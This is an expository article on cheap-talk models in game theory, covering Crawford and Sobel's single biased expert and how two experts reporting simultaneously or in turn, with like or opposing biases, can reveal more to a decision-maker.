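# Consulting several biased experts: multi-sender and multidimensional cheap talk

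## One biased expert, and what full revelation means

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, binds nobody and contains claims the listener can't check. Much professional advice is like this. When a stockbroker recommends a share or an investment bank recommends a merger, the client has to act without seeing what the adviser saw, and the adviser often has a stake in what the client does. Game theorists use models of cheap talk to study how much information gets across when both sides understand this.

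If an expert and a decision-maker want the same thing, the expert can tell everything he knows and the decision-maker can believe it. If their interests are exactly opposed, talking achieves no more than silence. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate game theory course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) credits Thomas Schelling with noting this contrast in 1960 and describes the cases in between as the starting point for *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). That paper models one expert and one decision-maker whose interests partly agree, and finds that the expert conveys some of what he knows but never all of it. Later work added more experts, and then questions with several dimensions, to find out whether the decision-maker could learn the rest.

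### The game

An unknown number θ, the state, lies between 0 and 1 and determines which action is best for the decision-maker. The expert observes θ. The decision-maker knows only how likely each value is. He sends her a message m, she hears it, and she chooses an action y. Her loss is

(y − θ)²

and his loss is

(y − θ − b)².

She wants the action to equal the state θ, and he wants it to equal θ plus his bias, b. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses the example of a spending agency that reports to a treasury, where θ is the budget that local conditions justify and the agency would like somewhat more. If b were negative, the expert would want less than θ, and everything below would hold with the directions reversed.

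The message m appears in neither loss, which is why the model is called cheap talk. Because losses are squared, the decision-maker's best action is the average value of θ given her beliefs. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) calls the model with squared losses and every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely the uniform-quadratic case. Nearly all the worked examples in the literature use it.

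The model makes some strong assumptions. Both parties know b, so the decision-maker knows exactly how biased her adviser is. They also start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is. Neither can make binding promises, so she cannot commit to a rule such as "I will do what you say up to a ceiling", and he cannot commit to a disclosure policy. Wolitzky uses these two missing commitments to distinguish cheap talk from related models of delegation and persuasion, in which one party or the other can commit.

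To predict behaviour, theorists look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This consists of a plan for the expert (what to say in each state), a plan for the decision-maker (what to do after each message) and a set of beliefs for her (what she thinks about θ after each message). It has to meet three conditions:

- After every message, her action is the best one given her beliefs.
- In every state, his message is the best one for him, given how she will respond.
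- Her beliefs follow from his plan by Bayes' rule, wherever Bayes' rule applies.

Full revelation is an equilibrium in which she always learns the exact state θ, so y = θ. Her loss is then zero, the lowest possible.

### Why she cannot take him at his word

Suppose b > 0 and the decision-maker believes every report m, so she chooses the action y = m. When the state is θ, the expert wants the action θ + b, so he reports θ + b instead of θ, and she is wrong to believe him.

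She might try to correct for this by subtracting b from whatever he says. He would then report θ + 2b and get θ + b again. Changing the code does not help either. Any language that identifies each state exactly contains some message meaning "the state is θ + b", and that is the message he will send. (If θ is within b of the top of the scale, he sends the message for 1.)

Full revelation fails when the expert can gain by exaggerating slightly. Wolitzky shows this with a version in which θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and b is 3/16. An expert who sees 0 and admits it gets an action 3/16 below his ideal. If he claims 1/4 instead, the action is only 1/16 above his ideal, so he lies. With a bias below 1/8, the smallest lie would overshoot his ideal by more than the truth falls short, so he would be honest. Adding states between 0 and 1 makes the smallest lie smaller, and on a continuous scale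 any positive bias prevents full revelation.

### He reveals an interval

The four-value example also suggests how a biased expert can be credible. If the language has only a few words, exaggerating means jumping to the next word, and the jump may be too big to be worth it. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the expert in effect divides the scale into a finite number of intervals and tells the decision-maker only which one contains θ.

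The number is finite because two actions that she sometimes takes cannot lie too close together. Call them y and y′, with y the lower. At some state between y and y′, the expert is indifferent between the two actions. His losses are symmetric, so his ideal action at that state is the midpoint of y and y′. His ideal is b above the state, and the state is no lower than y, so the midpoint is at least b above y. That puts y′ at least 2b above y, and only finitely many actions spaced that far apart fit on a scale of length 1.

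In the uniform-quadratic case, a short calculation gives the break points between the N intervals, written a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂, …, a_N = 1.

 The last of them, the one with n = N, is simply the top of the scale. Hearing that θ lies between two neighbouring break points, she chooses the midpoint. An expert who sees a state exactly at a break point must be indifferent between the action just below and the action just above, or he would want to move the boundary. Setting his two losses equal gives

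aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which means that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The solution is

aₙ = n/N − 2n(N − n)b.

The lowest interval is the shortest, and it must have positive length. Jain and Roy show that the expert can therefore send N messages only if b is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)).

The example b = 1/40 comes from Krishna and Morgan, and later sections use it as a benchmark. At most four messages are possible at this bias. Four require b to be below 1/24 and five require it to be below 1/40, since at exactly 1/40 the lowest of five intervals would have zero length. With N = 4, the formula puts the breaks at 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10, so the intervals have lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The decision-maker responds with 1/20, 4/20, 9/20 or 16/20. An expert who sees θ = 0.3 wants 0.325, which is halfway between 0.20 and 0.45, so he is indifferent between the messages on either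 side of that break.

Low reports are more precise than high ones. The expert wants a high action, so a low report goes against his interest, and the decision maker can infer more from it.

Her expected loss is 0.0083. In general, her expected loss in an equilibrium with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. The first term would be her loss if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

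| Bias b | Messages | Break points | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 4 | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0083 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 0.0159 |
| 1/9 | 2 | 5/18 | 0.0332 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

The expert loses from this too. His expected loss is hers plus b², or about 0.0090 when b is 1/40. If he could commit to telling the truth, it would be b² alone, about 0.0006. Before seeing the state, he would prefer to make that commitment, but once he has seen it, he has an incentive to exaggerate.

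She could also let him decide. He would always choose θ + b, so she would lose b², again about 0.0006, which is less than a tenth of what she loses by listening to him and then deciding herself. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, attribute to Dessein (2002) the general point that delegating beats consulting a single expert when the bias is small enough. So a panel of experts has to do a good deal better than one expert before she gains by keeping the decision.

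### Babbling, and which equilibrium to expect

The last row of the table is a case of babbling, an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them. Babbling is the only equilibrium when b is 1/4 or more, but it is also an equilibrium for smaller biases. The expert loses nothing by talking at random if the decision-maker ignores him, and she has no reason to listen to random messages.

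Other equilibria lie between babbling and the best one. When b is 1/40, for example, the expert may use one, two, three or four messages. Crawford and Sobel's theorem is that an equilibrium exists for every number of messages up to the maximum, though their proof contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counterexample to the faulty steps and a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

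Most authors assume that the parties play the equilibrium with the most messages. One reason is that both parties prefer it before the expert sees the state. Another is a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008, which requires that an expert who sees the lowest possible state should not wish he could prove it. With b = 1/40 and three messages, an expert who sees θ = 0 gets an action of about 0.117 when he wants 0.025, so he would much rather prove to her that the state is 0. With four messages he gets 0.05, which is as far from his ideal as 0 is, so he gains nothing from proof. These are good reasons to expect the four-message equilibrium, but the definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not exclude the others. Results about what several experts "can" reveal usually describe the best equilibrium, and babbling is always an equilibrium too.

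### What she may believe when reports conflict

The third condition on an equilibrium, that beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, leaves some beliefs undetermined. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence. That probability is zero when the evidence could not occur under the experts' plans, so the rule gives no answer.

With one expert, the gap causes no problem. If he sends a message the plan never calls for, the decision-maker can treat it as one the plan does call for, so he gains nothing by sending it. If he is supposed to report θ exactly, he could truthfully report any number from 0 to 1, so Bayes' rule determines her beliefs after each of these reports.

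Now suppose two experts observe θ and both are supposed to report it exactly. If one says 0.30 and the other 0.31, at least one has deviated, and the decision maker cannot tell who. Such reports are called incompatible because they could not arise if every expert followed the equilibrium. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, point out that her belief after incompatible reports can be any probability distribution over the states. She may even conclude that the state is 1, because perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not require the common-sense belief that θ is around 0.3, or that one of the two experts told the truth.

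This matters because her beliefs determine her action, and the threat of a bad action can keep the experts honest. To construct a fully revealing equilibrium, one can look for a belief that leads her, after any disagreement, to an action neither expert would want to provoke. Wolitzky calls the crudest version "shooting the senders". However, her action must be the best response to some belief, so when θ lies between 0 and 1 she can threaten to choose 0 or 1 but not 5. The size of the scale therefore matters a great deal once there is more than one expert.

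Because of this freedom, a proof that full revelation is possible may rest on beliefs that no sensible person would hold. A proof that it is impossible is stronger, since it holds for every belief, including the strange ones. Several theorists have proposed stricter requirements on beliefs, but Ambrus and Lu keep the weak definition, mainly because no stricter one has won general acceptance for games with a continuous range of actions. They also note that threats of this kind fail if the experts observe the state with even slight errors, because honest experts will then sometimes disagree.

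### What a second expert could add

Both experts observe θ perfectly, so the usual reason for seeking a second opinion, that the first adviser may have missed something, does not apply. Either expert could reveal θ alone if he were willing to.

The second expert could still say something that the first leaves out. Krishna and Morgan consider one expert with a bias of 1/40 and another with a bias of 1/9, and suppose that neither knows the decision-maker is consulting the other. The first divides the scale at 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10, and the second at 5/18. Combining the two reports gives her all four break points and lowers her expected loss from 0.0083 to 0.0081. This small gain depends on the experts not knowing about each other. An expert who knows about his rival will reconsider what to say, because the effect of his message then depends on the other's report.

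Any larger gain has to come from that interaction. The decision-maker would have to use each expert's report to check the other's, so that neither expert gains by misreporting. Whether she can do this depends partly on whether the experts have like biases (both pull the action in the same direction) or opposing biases, and partly on whether each reports before hearing the other.

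## Two experts who report at the same time on one question

Suppose two experts observe θ exactly, and each reports without seeing the other's report. Expert 1 has bias b₁, expert 2 has bias b₂, and everyone knows both biases. Can the decision-maker learn θ by comparing the reports?

When the reports match, the decision maker chooses the action they name. It is harder to specify what she does when they differ. In a truthful equilibrium, each expert expects the other to tell the truth, so he expects a lie of his own to cause a mismatch. He will be honest if he likes her response to that mismatch no better than the action he gets by telling the truth.

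Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that if the experts can fully reveal θ using any code, they can also do so by reporting θ truthfully. In any fully revealing equilibrium, each message can be replaced with the name of a state in which the expert would send it. Lying about the state then amounts to sending the message meant for another state, which the expert could already do but had no reason to.

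### Like biases: believe the lower report

Suppose both experts want a higher action than is best for the decision maker, with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. She can use the simple rule of believing the lower report.

Say θ is 0.5 and expert 2 reports 0.5. If expert 1 reports 0.6, the lower report is still 0.5 and the action doesn't change. If he reports 0.48, she chooses 0.48, which is further from his ideal of 0.525 than 0.5 is. He can't do better than tell the truth, and neither can expert 2, for the same reason, so she learns θ exactly. If she had consulted only expert 1, her expected loss would have been 0.0083.

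The decision maker can't fully trust a lone expert because he can push the action up. Under this rule he can only push it down, and he doesn't want to. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the biases, and Ambrus and Takahashi prove that two experts who lean the same way can always reveal everything. An expert with a bias of 1/4 or more conveys nothing on his own, but two such experts who lean the same way can fully inform her when she consults them together. She needs to know only the direction of their biases. If both wanted too low an action, she would believe the higher report.

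The rule also has to be rational for her. If she hears 0.5 and 0.6 and chooses 0.5, she must believe that θ is 0.5 on average. The simplest such belief is that the expert who said 0.6 was lying, which is fairly natural to believe about someone who wants a high action. She could also hold the harsher belief that θ is 0 whenever the reports differ, which would work because no upward-biased expert would want to lead her to it.

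The rule's weakness is that the experts face no penalty for exaggerating. Each is honest only because exaggerating wouldn't help him while the other is honest, and Battaglini points out that this leaves room for collusion. If the two experts meet beforehand when θ is 0.5, they can agree to report 0.525. Expert 1 then gets his ideal action and expert 2 gets closer to his. Neither wants to break the agreement, because on his own he could only lower the action. A decision-maker who suspected such a meeting would stop trusting the lower report. The rule also fails when one expert hears the other's report before giving his own.

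### Opposing biases: two lies to deter at once

Suppose expert 1 wants a higher action than the decision maker does and expert 2 wants a lower one, so b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative. If she believes the lower report, expert 2 will understate. If she believes the higher one, expert 1 will overstate. If she takes the average, both will exaggerate in opposite directions. She needs a response to disagreement that neither expert would want to bring about.

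Suppose expert 1 reports θ and expert 2 reports a different number, θ′. If only one of them lied, either the state is θ′ and expert 1 lied, or the state is θ and expert 2 lied. The decision maker can't tell which, so the same action has to make both lies unprofitable.

Take expert 1's lie first. The state is θ′, and if he had told the truth, the action would have been θ′. That is b₁ below his ideal, θ′ + b₁. He gains from any action less than b₁ away from his ideal, which means any action strictly between θ′ and θ′ + 2b₁. To deter him, her action must lie outside

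(θ′, θ′ + 2b₁).

If instead the state is θ and expert 2 lied, the truth would have given him an action |b₂| above his ideal. He gains from anything strictly between θ − 2|b₂| and θ, so her action must also lie outside

(θ − 2|b₂|, θ).

A fully revealing equilibrium, in which both experts report honestly, exists if and only if she can find such an action for every possible pair of different reports.

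Suppose the experts have biases of +0.2 and −0.2, and expert 1 reports 0.6 while expert 2 reports 0.4. Actions between 0.4 and 0.8 would reward expert 1 for lying, and actions between 0.2 and 0.6 would reward expert 2. To deter both lies, the decision maker has to choose an action of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. The table shows her options for several pairs of reports with the same biases.

| Expert 1 (+0.2) reports | Expert 2 (−0.2) reports | Actions that reward a lie by expert 1 | Actions that reward a lie by expert 2 | Actions that deter both |
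|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | between 0.60 and 1 | between 0 and 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60, or exactly 0 or 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | between 0.49 and 0.89 | between 0.10 and 0.50 | at most 0.10, or at least 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | between 0.40 and 0.80 | between 0.20 and 0.60 | at most 0.20, or at least 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | between 0.30 and 0.70 | below 0.35 | at least 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | between 0.30 and 0.70 | between 0.40 and 0.80 | at most 0.30, or at least 0.80 |

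In the first row, each expert has reported against his own interest, and a compromise is enough to deter both. In the other rows, each report leans in the direction its author prefers. A compromise then gives one or both experts what they want, so she has to choose something else.

### When a deterrent always exists

The scale runs only from 0 to 1, so the point she needs may lie outside it.

If expert 1's report θ is lower than expert 2's report θ′, any action between the two reports deters both experts from misreporting, because expert 1 would gain only from an action above θ′ and expert 2 only from one below θ. Battaglini's example of a fully revealing equilibrium uses the midpoint.

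If θ is higher than θ′, she can try the action 0. It can't tempt expert 1, because it is no higher than θ′. It deters expert 2 as long as θ is at least 2|b₂|. If θ is smaller than that, she can try the action 1 instead. This can't tempt expert 2, and it deters expert 1 as long as θ′ + 2b₁ is at most 1. Since θ′ is below θ, and θ is below 2|b₂|, that is guaranteed if 2|b₂| + 2b₁ is at most 1. So a deterrent exists for every pair of reports when

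b₁ + |b₂| ≤ 1/2.

When b₁ + |b₂| is greater than 1/2, some pairs of reports leave the decision maker with no action that deters both experts from lying. Since 1 − 2b₁ is then smaller than 2|b₂|, expert 1 can report θ and expert 2 a slightly lower θ′, with both reports between these two numbers. Every action above θ′ tempts expert 1 to lie, and every action below θ tempts expert 2. Because θ′ is below θ, the two ranges overlap and together cover every available action.

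Biases of +0.3 and −0.3 are 0.6 apart, which is too far for the decision maker to deter both experts from lying. Suppose expert 1 reports 0.55 and expert 2 reports 0.45. If the state is 0.45, expert 1 has lied, and his ideal action is 0.75. The decision maker might try to deter him by overshooting that ideal, but she can go no higher than 1, which is only 0.25 away from it. The truth would have led to an action 0.30 away, so he still gains by lying. If she chooses 0 instead, expert 2 gains the same amount by lying when the state is 0.55. Any action in between also rewards at least one of them for lying.

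This result comes from two papers. Krishna and Morgan showed in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) that committee members with differing biases can reveal everything to a legislature that is free to choose any policy. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) describes Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for equal and opposite biases of up to 1/4 each, so the two biases add up to at most 1/2. Battaglini gave the exact condition for unequal biases. It appears in his 1999 working paper, and Ambrus and Takahashi credit it to the version published in *Econometrica* in 2002.

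When the condition fails, she can't get arbitrarily close to full revelation either. Ambrus and Takahashi prove this for equilibria in which nobody randomizes. Their argument implies that with biases of +0.3 and −0.3, her action in any such equilibrium misses θ by more than 0.03 either in every state from 0.44 to 0.46 or in every state from 0.54 to 0.56. If her action were within 0.03 of θ in some state from each range, one of the experts could gain by behaving as if the other state were true.

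The 1/2 in the condition is half the length of the scale. Longer scales leave room for harsher responses, so they allow larger biases. Ambrus and Takahashi note that the probabilities of the states make no difference, so even very unlikely states count. Suppose θ could lie anywhere up to 1.2, but had only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 1. Half the length of the scale is now 0.6, so experts with biases of +0.3 and −0.3 can reveal everything. The decision-maker can answer reports of 0.55 and 0.45 with an action of 1.05 or more, even though only a state she had thought almost impossible would justify it.

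### What she has to believe

Small disagreements require the most extreme actions. With biases of +0.2 and −0.2, reports of 0.50 and 0.49 require an action of at most 0.10 or at least 0.89. Reports of 0.35 and 0.30 require an action of at least 0.70, twice the higher report. Bringing the reports closer together doesn't allow a more moderate action, because the temptation to lie comes from the biases, which don't change. When the reports nearly coincide, the two ranges of actions that would tempt each expert to lie are adjacent and together cover 0.8 of the scale.

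Battaglini observes that full revelation would be much easier to achieve if the decision-maker could commit in advance to punishing disagreement, since she could promise to do something that both experts dislike. In cheap talk she can't make such a commitment, so her beliefs have to justify her action. To choose 0.2 after hearing 0.6 and 0.4, she has to believe that θ is 0.2 on average, and to choose 0 she has to be certain that θ is 0.

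She could not believe this if she thought that one of the experts was telling the truth, because she would then put all her weight on 0.4 and 0.6. Her average estimate would fall somewhere between them, where every action rewards a lie. So she has to believe that both experts may have lied, and in a strange way. If θ were 0.2, expert 2's ideal action would be 0, yet he has reported 0.4, exaggerating in the direction he dislikes. The same problem arises with expert 1 if she chooses 0.8 instead, because he would then have understated a state that he would like to overstate.

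Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows even beliefs like these, but the belief she needs is less strange when the reports are far apart. After 0.80 and 0.30, she can choose 0.30 or 0.80, so she can believe one expert and assume that the other lied. This works whenever the reports differ by at least twice one of the biases. She needs to disbelieve both experts only when they nearly agree, which is when most people would be inclined to believe them both.

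Battaglini calls the beliefs "ad hoc" and describes the equilibria they support as "just a theoretical possibility". But opposing experts are more reliable than like-minded ones in one respect. They cannot both gain by colluding, because any action that expert 1 prefers to θ is above it and any action that expert 2 prefers is below it. The lower-report rule rests on a reasonable belief, but like-minded experts have an incentive to collude to defeat it.

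A less contrived belief is that disagreement carries no information. She then keeps her initial belief and chooses 1/2 after any mismatch. Gilligan and Krehbiel built an equilibrium on this belief in 1989, as Battaglini and colleagues explain. With equal and opposite biases of size b, the threat of 1/2 keeps both experts honest when θ is at least 2b away from 1/2. Nearer the middle, one of them would prefer 1/2 to the truth, so she learns only that θ is in that range. With biases of +0.2 and −0.2, she learns the exact state only when it is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Her expected loss is 16b³/3, or about 0.043, compared with 0.061 in the best equilibrium with just one of these experts. Adding the second expert therefore removes about 30 per cent of her loss if she treats disagreement as uninformative, and all of it if she is willing to believe that two experts who almost agree are both far from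 the truth.

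## Two experts who speak in turn

An adviser often hears another's advice before giving his own, as when a minister consults two departments in the same meeting. Krishna and Morgan study this situation in *A Model of Expertise*. Both experts observe θ exactly, and everyone knows both biases. Expert 1 reports publicly, expert 2 hears him and then reports, and the decision-maker then chooses an action.

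Because expert 2 can adapt his report to what expert 1 has said, he may prefer to go along with a lie instead of exposing it. Krishna and Morgan prove that full revelation is then impossible, whether the experts are biased in the same direction or in opposite directions. How much the decision-maker still learns depends heavily on which is the case.

### Why the lower-report rule fails

Suppose the experts again have like biases of 1/40 and 1/9, and the decision-maker believes the lower report. The state is 0.5, but Expert 1 exaggerates slightly and reports 0.52. Expert 2 wants an action of 0.611. If he reports 0.5, the action is 0.5. If he repeats 0.52, the action is 0.52, which is closer to what he wants, so he repeats it. Expert 1 wants 0.525, so he gains too, and he would gain more by reporting 0.525.

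Under the honest plan, expert 2 tells the truth even after expert 1 has exaggerated. Expert 2 loses nothing by planning this as long as expert 1 never exaggerates, but wouldn't follow through if expert 1 did. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such plans because it requires each party to act optimally even after messages that nobody sends in equilibrium.

Other rules run into the same problem. Suppose the decision-maker sometimes chooses y′ and sometimes a slightly higher action y″, with a gap between them smaller than either expert's bias. In the state where y′ is exactly right for her, both experts prefer y″, so expert 1 can send the report that goes with y″. Expert 2 can't gain by pushing the action higher still. If he could, he would already have done so in the state where y″ is right, since he wants an even higher action there. He therefore accepts y″, and expert 1's exaggeration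 succeeds. Her actions must therefore be some distance apart, and only finitely many fit on the scale, as with a single expert.

### A second expert with a like bias

When expert 1 has a bias of 1/40 and expert 2 a bias of 1/9, the decision-maker does best to consult expert 1 alone. The table shows the expected losses under several arrangements, which are Krishna and Morgan's expected utilities without the minus sign.

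| Whom she consults | Break points | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 alone (bias 1/40) | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0083 |
| Expert 2 alone (bias 1/9) | 5/18 | 0.0332 |
| Both, neither aware of the other | 1/10, 5/18, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0081 |
| Both in turn, an equilibrium in which expert 2 restrains expert 1 | 1/180, 22/180, 61/180 | 0.0250 |
| Both in turn, the best equilibrium that uses both | 1/72, 23/180, 41/120 | 0.0247 |

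The third row is not an equilibrium once the experts know about each other. Near 1/10, for example, expert 1 would gain by inducing a higher action.

In the fourth row, expert 2 does influence what expert 1 says. The decision-maker's two lowest actions there are 0.003 and 0.064, and the break between them is at 1/180, or about 0.006. In states just above that break, expert 1 prefers 0.003. But if he suggests it, expert 2 objects and the action jumps to 0.231, so expert 1 accepts 0.064. A lone expert has to be indifferent at every break, but neither expert is indifferent at this one. Expert 2's influence doesn't improve the decision-maker's information, because the problem with an upward-biased expert is that he wants too high an action, and expert 2 only stops expert 1 from getting a lower one.

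Her losses depend on the lengths of the intervals. When she consults expert 1 alone, each interval is 0.1 longer than the one below it. In the last row, this is still true of the first three intervals, but expert 2 determines the last break, and his larger bias makes the top interval 4/9 longer than the one below it. The four lengths are about 0.014, 0.114, 0.214 and 0.658. The top interval covers almost two-thirds of the scale and accounts for 96 per cent of her loss.

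The same reasoning works for any two upward biases. At each break, the less biased expert must like the lower action at least as much as the higher one. Otherwise, both experts would prefer the higher action in states just below the break, and they would exaggerate together. Each interval must therefore be at least 4b longer than the one below, where b is the smaller bias. The less biased expert on his own produces intervals that grow by exactly 4b, the least possible. Adding the other expert can only make the intervals more uneven, and uneven intervals raise the total loss because the loss from an interval rises with the cube of its length.

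So the decision-maker should consult only the less biased expert, however close the two biases are and whoever would have spoken first. She can't gain from the more biased expert, though she can avoid the damage by ignoring him. Krishna and Morgan compare the effect to Gresham's law: "Bad advice drives out good advice." Before he sees the state, even the more biased expert agrees that she should consult only the other, because his expected loss is hers plus the square of his bias.

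This proof covers only monotonic equilibria, in which a higher state never leads to a lower action. Every equilibrium with one expert is monotonic, but with two experts there are exceptions. Krishna and Morgan give an example with biases of 11/160 for expert 1 and 3/20 for expert 2:

| State | Action |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 0.1475 |
| 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.28 to 0.34 | 0.1475 |
| above 0.34 | 0.67 |

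Between 0.28 and 0.34, all three parties would rather have 0.19 than 0.1475. But if expert 1 suggests 0.19, expert 2 objects and gets 0.67, which expert 1 likes less than 0.1475. In this equilibrium, the decision-maker's expected loss is about 0.027, compared with 0.022 if she consults expert 1 alone. Krishna and Morgan show that in the uniform-quadratic case, every equilibrium is monotonic if the first speaker is at least as biased as the second, so the result has no exceptions for that order. If the less biased expert speaks first, their proof doesn't rule out a non-monotonic equilibrium that is better for the decision-maker than consulting that expert alone.

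The result also depends on the experts' messages being cheap talk. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) considers two upward-biased experts who decide whether to disclose what they know and who incur a cost if they conceal it. If they move in turn, the decision-maker always does better than with the first expert alone.

### Opposing biases

Now suppose expert 1 has a bias of −1/12 and expert 2 has a bias of +1/12. Expert 1 alone would divide the scale in two at 2/3, and expert 2 alone would divide it at 1/3. In either case, the decision-maker's expected loss would be 0.028.

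Together the experts can divide the range of θ into three intervals. Expert 1, who wants low actions, says whether θ is above 7/9. If it isn't, expert 2, who wants high actions, says whether it is below 2/9. The decision-maker then chooses the midpoint of the interval that contains θ, which is 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9. Each expert reports the news he dislikes, because that is the news he can report credibly. When θ is 2/9, expert 2 wants 0.306, which is halfway between 1/9 and 1/2, so he is indifferent between those two actions. When θ is 7/9, expert 1 wants 0.694 and is likewise indifferent between 1/2 and 8/9. The decision-maker's expected loss falls to 0.016.

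This is still only three messages. For the same kind of experts, Krishna and Morgan found an equilibrium in which the decision maker learns the exact state most of the time.

### Testing whether an objection is self-serving

In this equilibrium, expert 1 reports the state and expert 2 either agrees or objects. The decision-maker normally follows expert 1. If expert 2 asks for a higher action, the decision-maker considers whether expert 2 would gain from that action if expert 1's report were true.

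Suppose expert 1 has reported m₁. If that is the true state, expert 2's ideal action is m₁ + b₂, and he prefers any action strictly between m₁ and m₁ + 2b₂ to m₁ itself. The decision maker ignores a request in that range and chooses m₁, because expert 2 would gain from the request even if expert 1 had been honest. He would not gain from a request for m₁ + 2b₂ or more if expert 1 had been honest, so she takes such a request as a sign that expert 1 lied and does what expert 2 asks.

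Suppose the experts have biases of −1/12 and +1/12 and the state is 0.5. If expert 1 reports 0.5, expert 2 could object, but the resulting action would be 0.667 or more. Expert 2 wants 0.583, so 0.667 is as bad for him as 0.5 and anything higher is worse. He gains nothing by objecting, so he agrees with expert 1.

Expert 1 would like an action of 0.417, so he may be tempted to understate. Suppose he reports 0.45. Expert 2 can then object and get any action from 0.617 upwards. His ideal is 0.583, so he prefers 0.617, which is 0.033 too high, to 0.45, which is 0.133 too low. He objects, the decision-maker chooses 0.617, and expert 1 ends up further from his ideal than if he had told the truth. If expert 1 reports 0.40 instead, expert 2 can object and get his ideal. Expert 2 is indifferent between objecting and not objecting when expert 1 is honest, so any understatement makes him object. Expert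 1 has no reason to overstate either, because that would only raise the action.

When the two experts disagree, the decision-maker always believes one of them. This is less strange than the beliefs she may need when opposing experts report at the same time. But her belief would still be wrong if expert 1 had understated θ slightly. In the example, she concludes that θ is 0.617 when it is 0.5.

The rule works only if m₁ + 2b₂ fits on the scale, that is, for states up to 1 − 2b₂. For higher states, expert 1 says only that θ is above 1 − 2b₂, and the decision-maker chooses the midpoint of that interval, 1 − b₂, whatever expert 2 says. The state falls in the interval with probability 2b₂, and her expected squared error is then (2b₂)²/12, so her total expected loss is

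(2b₂)³/12.

With biases of −1/12 and +1/12, she learns the state whenever it is below 5/6, and her loss is about 0.0004, about a fortieth of her loss in the three-message equilibrium.

No other rule could reveal all the states near the top. Suppose θ is above 1 − 2b₂, and expert 1 claims θ when the state is slightly higher. To deter him, expert 2 would need to be able to respond by triggering an action well above θ. But even when the claim is true, expert 2 prefers any action between θ and 1 to θ itself, so he would trigger the higher action then too, and the decision-maker would not choose θ when the state is θ.

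Adding an opposing expert improves on expert 2 alone whenever b₂ is below 1/2. If the decision maker consulted only expert 2, the highest possible break point would be below 1 − 2b₂. The two experts together therefore reveal the exact state everywhere below that break point, where he would have revealed only an interval, and they leave a shorter interval at the top.

Only the second speaker's bias appears in the loss, so the less biased expert should speak second. This order also removes a reason for expert 1 to misreport at the top of the scale. If his bias were only −0.01 and the state were 1, he would want an action of 0.99. The decision-maker's choice of 1 − b₂ could be well below 0.99, and expert 1 might gain by reporting a low number so that expert 2 would object and push the action to 1. He can't gain this way when his bias is at least half the size of expert 2's, as it is in this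 order.

When experts with biases of −0.2 and +0.2 speak in turn, her loss is 0.0053. Simultaneous reports can reduce it to zero, but only if she holds the strange beliefs about near-agreement. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, her loss is eight times as large as 0.0053. With biases of −0.3 and +0.3, that equilibrium conveys nothing, and neither does either expert alone, so her loss is 0.083. When the same experts speak in turn, they reveal every state below 0.4 and reduce her loss to 0.018.

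### Extremists and the order of speaking

The decision-maker can take an objection seriously only if expert 2 could ask for an action that he wouldn't want if expert 1 were honest. If b₂ is 1/2 or more, he prefers an action of 1 to an action equal to θ in every state (at exactly 1/2, he is indifferent when θ is 0). Krishna and Morgan call such an expert an extremist. All his requests for higher actions are self-serving, so the decision-maker has no reason to act on them, and expert 1 has no reason to fear them.

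If both experts are extremists, neither would reveal anything alone and neither can keep the other honest. Krishna and Morgan prove that babbling is then the only monotonic equilibrium. They call this the "crossfire effect" and mention *Crossfire*, an American television programme that regularly put an extremist from the right against one from the left. A more biased opponent is nearly as useful as a mild one until both experts are extremists, at which point the benefit of consulting opposed experts disappears.

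An extremist can be useful if he speaks first. Suppose one expert has a bias of −1/2 and the other a bias of +1/3. Neither would reveal anything if consulted alone. If the extremist speaks first, the other expert can check him, and the decision-maker learns the exact state whenever it is below 1/3. Her expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.025. If she reverses the order, the extremist has to do the checking, which he can't do credibly, and babbling is the only monotonic equilibrium.

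Krishna and Morgan expect a similar pattern with more than two experts. The least biased expert would determine how much of the scale the group reveals, as long as he doesn't speak first.

The best order depends on the decision, however. Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Sequential Communication*, analyse a choice among three actions with one biased and one unbiased expert. In their model, the unbiased expert should sometimes speak first "in order to silence him". The decision-maker may even prefer to replace the unbiased expert with a second biased one.

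### Letting the first expert reply

In the version of their paper published in 2001, Krishna and Morgan add a rebuttal. Expert 1 speaks, expert 2 responds, and expert 1 can then reply before the decision-maker acts. With opposing biases, this can restore full revelation if

|b₁| + |b₂| ≤ 1/2,

which is the same condition as for experts who report at the same time.

The rebuttal helps because the two experts can check different parts of the scale. Expert 2, who wants high actions, can check any report up to 1 − 2b₂. Expert 1, who wants low actions, can check any report above 2|b₁| by the same test in the other direction. If |b₁| + b₂ is at most 1/2, these two ranges cover the whole scale.

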